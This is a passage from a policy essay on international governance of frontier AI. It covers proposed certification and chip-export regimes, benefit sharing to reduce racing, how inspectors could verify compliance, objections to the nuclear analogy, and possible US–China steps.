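Because each state would inspect its own companies, foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn their secrets. Some researchers believe that states have used the IAEA to learn such secrets. A state without enough inspectors could ask the proposed organisation to monitor its companies. The proposal doesn't require worldwide agreement at the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could set the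 first standards and use their trade rules to attract others.

The import ban would be difficult to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with a model from an uncertified country. Sellers could keep records at each step, as they do for certified timber, but Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Open weights make the ban even harder to enforce, because a company in a certified state can download a foreign model without anything passing through customs.

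A ban would also become more expensive as more companies used AI. If China were uncertified and most of its factories used Chinese models, importers would have to give up a large share of their trade with China or make exceptions. The proposal leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, on the grounds that military agreements will take longer. A government could therefore keep some of its most dangerous work outside the system.

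### An agency backed by chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. The agency would set safety standards, check that developers followed them and help countries share in the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members could not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. This ban follows Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that don't comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards.

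Chips are a good target for international rules because so few companies can make them. According to Belfield, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods covered by one nuclear export group, while many steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiled chips also don't help a developer for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive for frontier training.

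Belfield proposes building the system in stages. Chip makers and the largest buyers would first report every transfer to a registry, which could begin with six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Each holder would then be responsible for the chips until it passed them on, and auditors would check random samples. Future chips might need regular electronic permission to keep working, so that a supplier could disable any that went missing.

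Random checks are good at detecting large-scale diversion of chips. Suppose a state has imported 100,000 chips and secretly passed on 2,000 of them. Auditors who try to locate 150 chips chosen at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the state has passed on only 20 chips, roughly enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, the chance falls to about 3%. The agreement could therefore make it hard to train a frontier model in secret, but would do little to stop people from running a published one.

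Belfield's domestic rules would let regulators decide whether companies may deploy high-risk models. If the agency made this requirement an international standard, a state that let a company publish such a model without approval could lose its chip supply. This would be a serious penalty for a country like the United Arab Emirates, whose large data centres use imported chips.

This leverage is much weaker against China, which Belfield expects to remain outside the agency. American export controls already deny China the best chips, and MiniMax has designed its M4 model for chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least let China get the controls relaxed by accepting verification. He thinks a fully Chinese chip supply is years or even decades away, so the offer could have some value to China. But any American president who made the offer would give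 up some of the lead the controls are meant to protect.

The plan assumes that better AI will keep requiring more chips. Belfield says the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training over many small sites. Training is already becoming more efficient, so the agreement would gradually do less to contain any particular capability.

### Can sharing reduce the pressure to race?

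Stafford and Trager argue that sharing knowledge can lower a rival's reason to race. Suppose a follower has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 10, and racing costs it 1. Racing is then worth 1 on average, so the follower should stay out if the leader offers it a share worth more than that. If the follower thinks the leader has only an even chance of keeping the promise, the share must be worth more than 2.

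The offer can fail if it helps the follower catch up, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warned. If the leader hands over training methods that raise the follower's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, racing becomes worth 3 to the follower, and the original offer is no longer enough. A share of the profits would raise the follower's chances much less.

Sharing safety knowledge may be a better place to start. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that sharing such knowledge also signals a wish to avoid a race. If one state worked out how to keep powerful AI systems under control and told the others, they would probably adopt its methods for their own protection.

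In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) consider offering benefits to a wider group of states on condition that they follow safety rules. A leading state could share computing power and data, access to its models, or money from selling them. The paper describes a proposal modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful nuclear technology. Under the proposal, members would commit to developing AI safely and to not giving high-risk frontier models to anyone outside the group.

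Such offers work only if recipients can't easily get the same thing elsewhere, so every open release by one producer state weakens the rewards the other can offer. Dennis and colleagues similarly worry that sharing may be redundant if companies spread the benefits anyway.

Recipients also have reason to be wary, because a leader could use shared access to force concessions from them or withdraw it once they relied on it. Dennis and colleagues think a country could end up more dependent than before. After the American order of June 2026, few governments would accept hosted access in exchange for lasting restraint without some protection against a cutoff. Money or installed chips would be harder to take back than hosted access.

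### What inspectors could check

States may refuse to sign an agreement if they can't tell whether others are complying, as the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* points out. How much they could find out depends on what the agreement limits.

| What an agreement limits | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Sales records and random audits | Small smuggled batches |
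| Large training runs | Visits to data centres and tests of the chips | Secret data centres |
| Open releases | Looking online | Very little, but they would be too late to stop one |
| Security of weights | Audits of companies' defences | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Research | Whistleblowers, interviews and reviews of code | Experiments on a few chips |

Large training runs are the easiest of these activities to detect in advance because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. Belfield describes a check that shows an inspector only whether a chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets. The inspector sends a small calculation to a randomly chosen chip and times the result. A late result may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run.

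Research is much harder to monitor. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how states could check compliance with a halt to superintelligence development, a far stricter agreement than one on open releases. He cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, for about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

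Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on more chips, which makes the work easier to detect. Inspectors could therefore check training on declared chips for unreported methods. A state with a secret data centre could avoid these checks, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

Scher lists 28 measures and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and a large project would need many of them to keep quiet. An agreement could pay them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But if AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need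 fewer people who might talk.

Inspectors might never discover a theft of weights, because a thief copies them and leaves the originals in place. Even after checking a company's locks and networks, inspectors can't prove that a foreign intelligence service has no copy. Scher doubts that companies could keep out a well-resourced state.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention, states agreed that any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Companies may also resist inspections. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his measures for political repression.

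Verification doesn't have to be perfect. When the two states bear all the harm, the confidence each needs in the other depends on how much it could earn by opening access. The same inspections could therefore be good enough for a model with little commercial value but inadequate for a very profitable one.

### The case against the nuclear model

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets countries share nuclear power technology while withholding the technology for making bombs. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) explains that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. AI can't be divided this way, because a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This makes it harder to offer states only the peaceful uses of AI in return for restraint.

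Hosted access partly addresses misuse, because a filter might detect a request for help making a nerve agent. Filtering works less well for hacking, where defenders and attackers make similar requests.

Private companies also build most AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. A government that signs an agreement therefore has to make its companies follow it, which it can do only with laws like those in the last section. The Outer Space Treaty sets a precedent by holding countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

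AI Frontiers objects that a treaty needs a clear line to enforce, and AI lacks one because it becomes more useful gradually, whereas even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. It also argues that export controls can't contain AI for long, because buyers smuggle chips, Chinese companies may learn to make better ones, and efficient methods reduce the number needed. It recommends learning from bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, such as ICAO. Trager and colleagues also use ICAO as a model, so their proposal avoids some of this criticism, but the chip controls they would add do not.

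Belfield replies that training a model is a physical process, even if the finished model may be intangible, and that governments can monitor it much as they monitor uranium enrichment. He thinks test results will gradually settle how dangerous the models are, and that smuggling has been limited so far. This is a good defence of controls on new frontier models, but it doesn't help with models already published. He also wrote it before Chinese companies released open-weight models that could attack simulated networks.

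Another objection is that these systems divide the world into countries that may have a technology and countries that may not. States without nuclear weapons have long made this complaint about the NPT, even though the nuclear powers promised to disarm, and the AI proposals contain no similar promise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI development may already exclude billions of people from its benefits, and further restrictions could make that worse.

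Belfield accepts that a chips agreement could look unfair and arrogant, but he argues that American export controls already affect the whole market and that an agreement would give countries a known way to regain access. A country that can't buy the chips it wants would be better off than it is now. It would still have little say in the rules, so Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier developers to sit on the board of their proposed organisation.

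Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into limiting what states do with AI. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through hacking, although neither country could stop the other from having hackers. A similar pledge between states could limit their use of AI in influence operations. Such pledges may last longer than controls on a fast-changing technology, but they don't bind criminals or terrorists, who are the main reason to worry about open release.

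### What Washington and Beijing might agree on

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step limits what their companies may publish. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake if, for example, a criminal group attacked one country and made the other look responsible. Chan gives this as a reason for a hotline in *AI risks from non-state actors*.

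Chan's essay comes from a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. He argues that both countries want to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI against them, and that they have unusual power to prevent it because they build nearly all the best models. He suggests common safety guidelines, so that an attacker refused by an American model can't switch to a Chinese one. He also wants the two governments to exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI.

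Exchanging that information could affect their decisions about open release. In the version of the two-state example where part of the harm falls abroad, each state thinks that opening first would bring it a harm of 3, less than its gain of 4. If shared evidence of attacks convinced both that the harm was actually 5, and that a second release would still add 2, opening first would no longer be worthwhile. Each state would then restrict if it thought the chance that the other would restrict was more than two in three, so evidence could have some of the effect of a penalty.

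Chan's guidelines would cover what models refuse to do, so they would do little about open weights. To address those, the two governments would have to agree on which models companies may publish, and the Chinese contributors may be more reluctant to support that. In a reply, Qi Haotian supports cooperation on specific dangers such as hacking and biological weapons but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, arguing that poorer countries need those capabilities to develop.

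In his reply, O'Hanlon is more pessimistic about control in general. Computers and biology laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that made nuclear weapons easier to monitor, and states have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He supports Chan's suggestions but thinks they will probably work only if the major powers stop using these technologies against each other.

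Qi recommends starting with small, practical steps. For example, the US and Chinese governments could warn each other before a company publishes a model with strong hacking abilities. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar warnings about large training runs, based on a US–Soviet agreement that required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. China's draft rules would require its government to be notified before open releases, and American officials already see some new models early through the voluntary review. Both governments could therefore give such warnings without giving up the right to publish. A few weeks' notice would let the other country repair some of its most important software, but it would also reveal the developer's progress to a rival.
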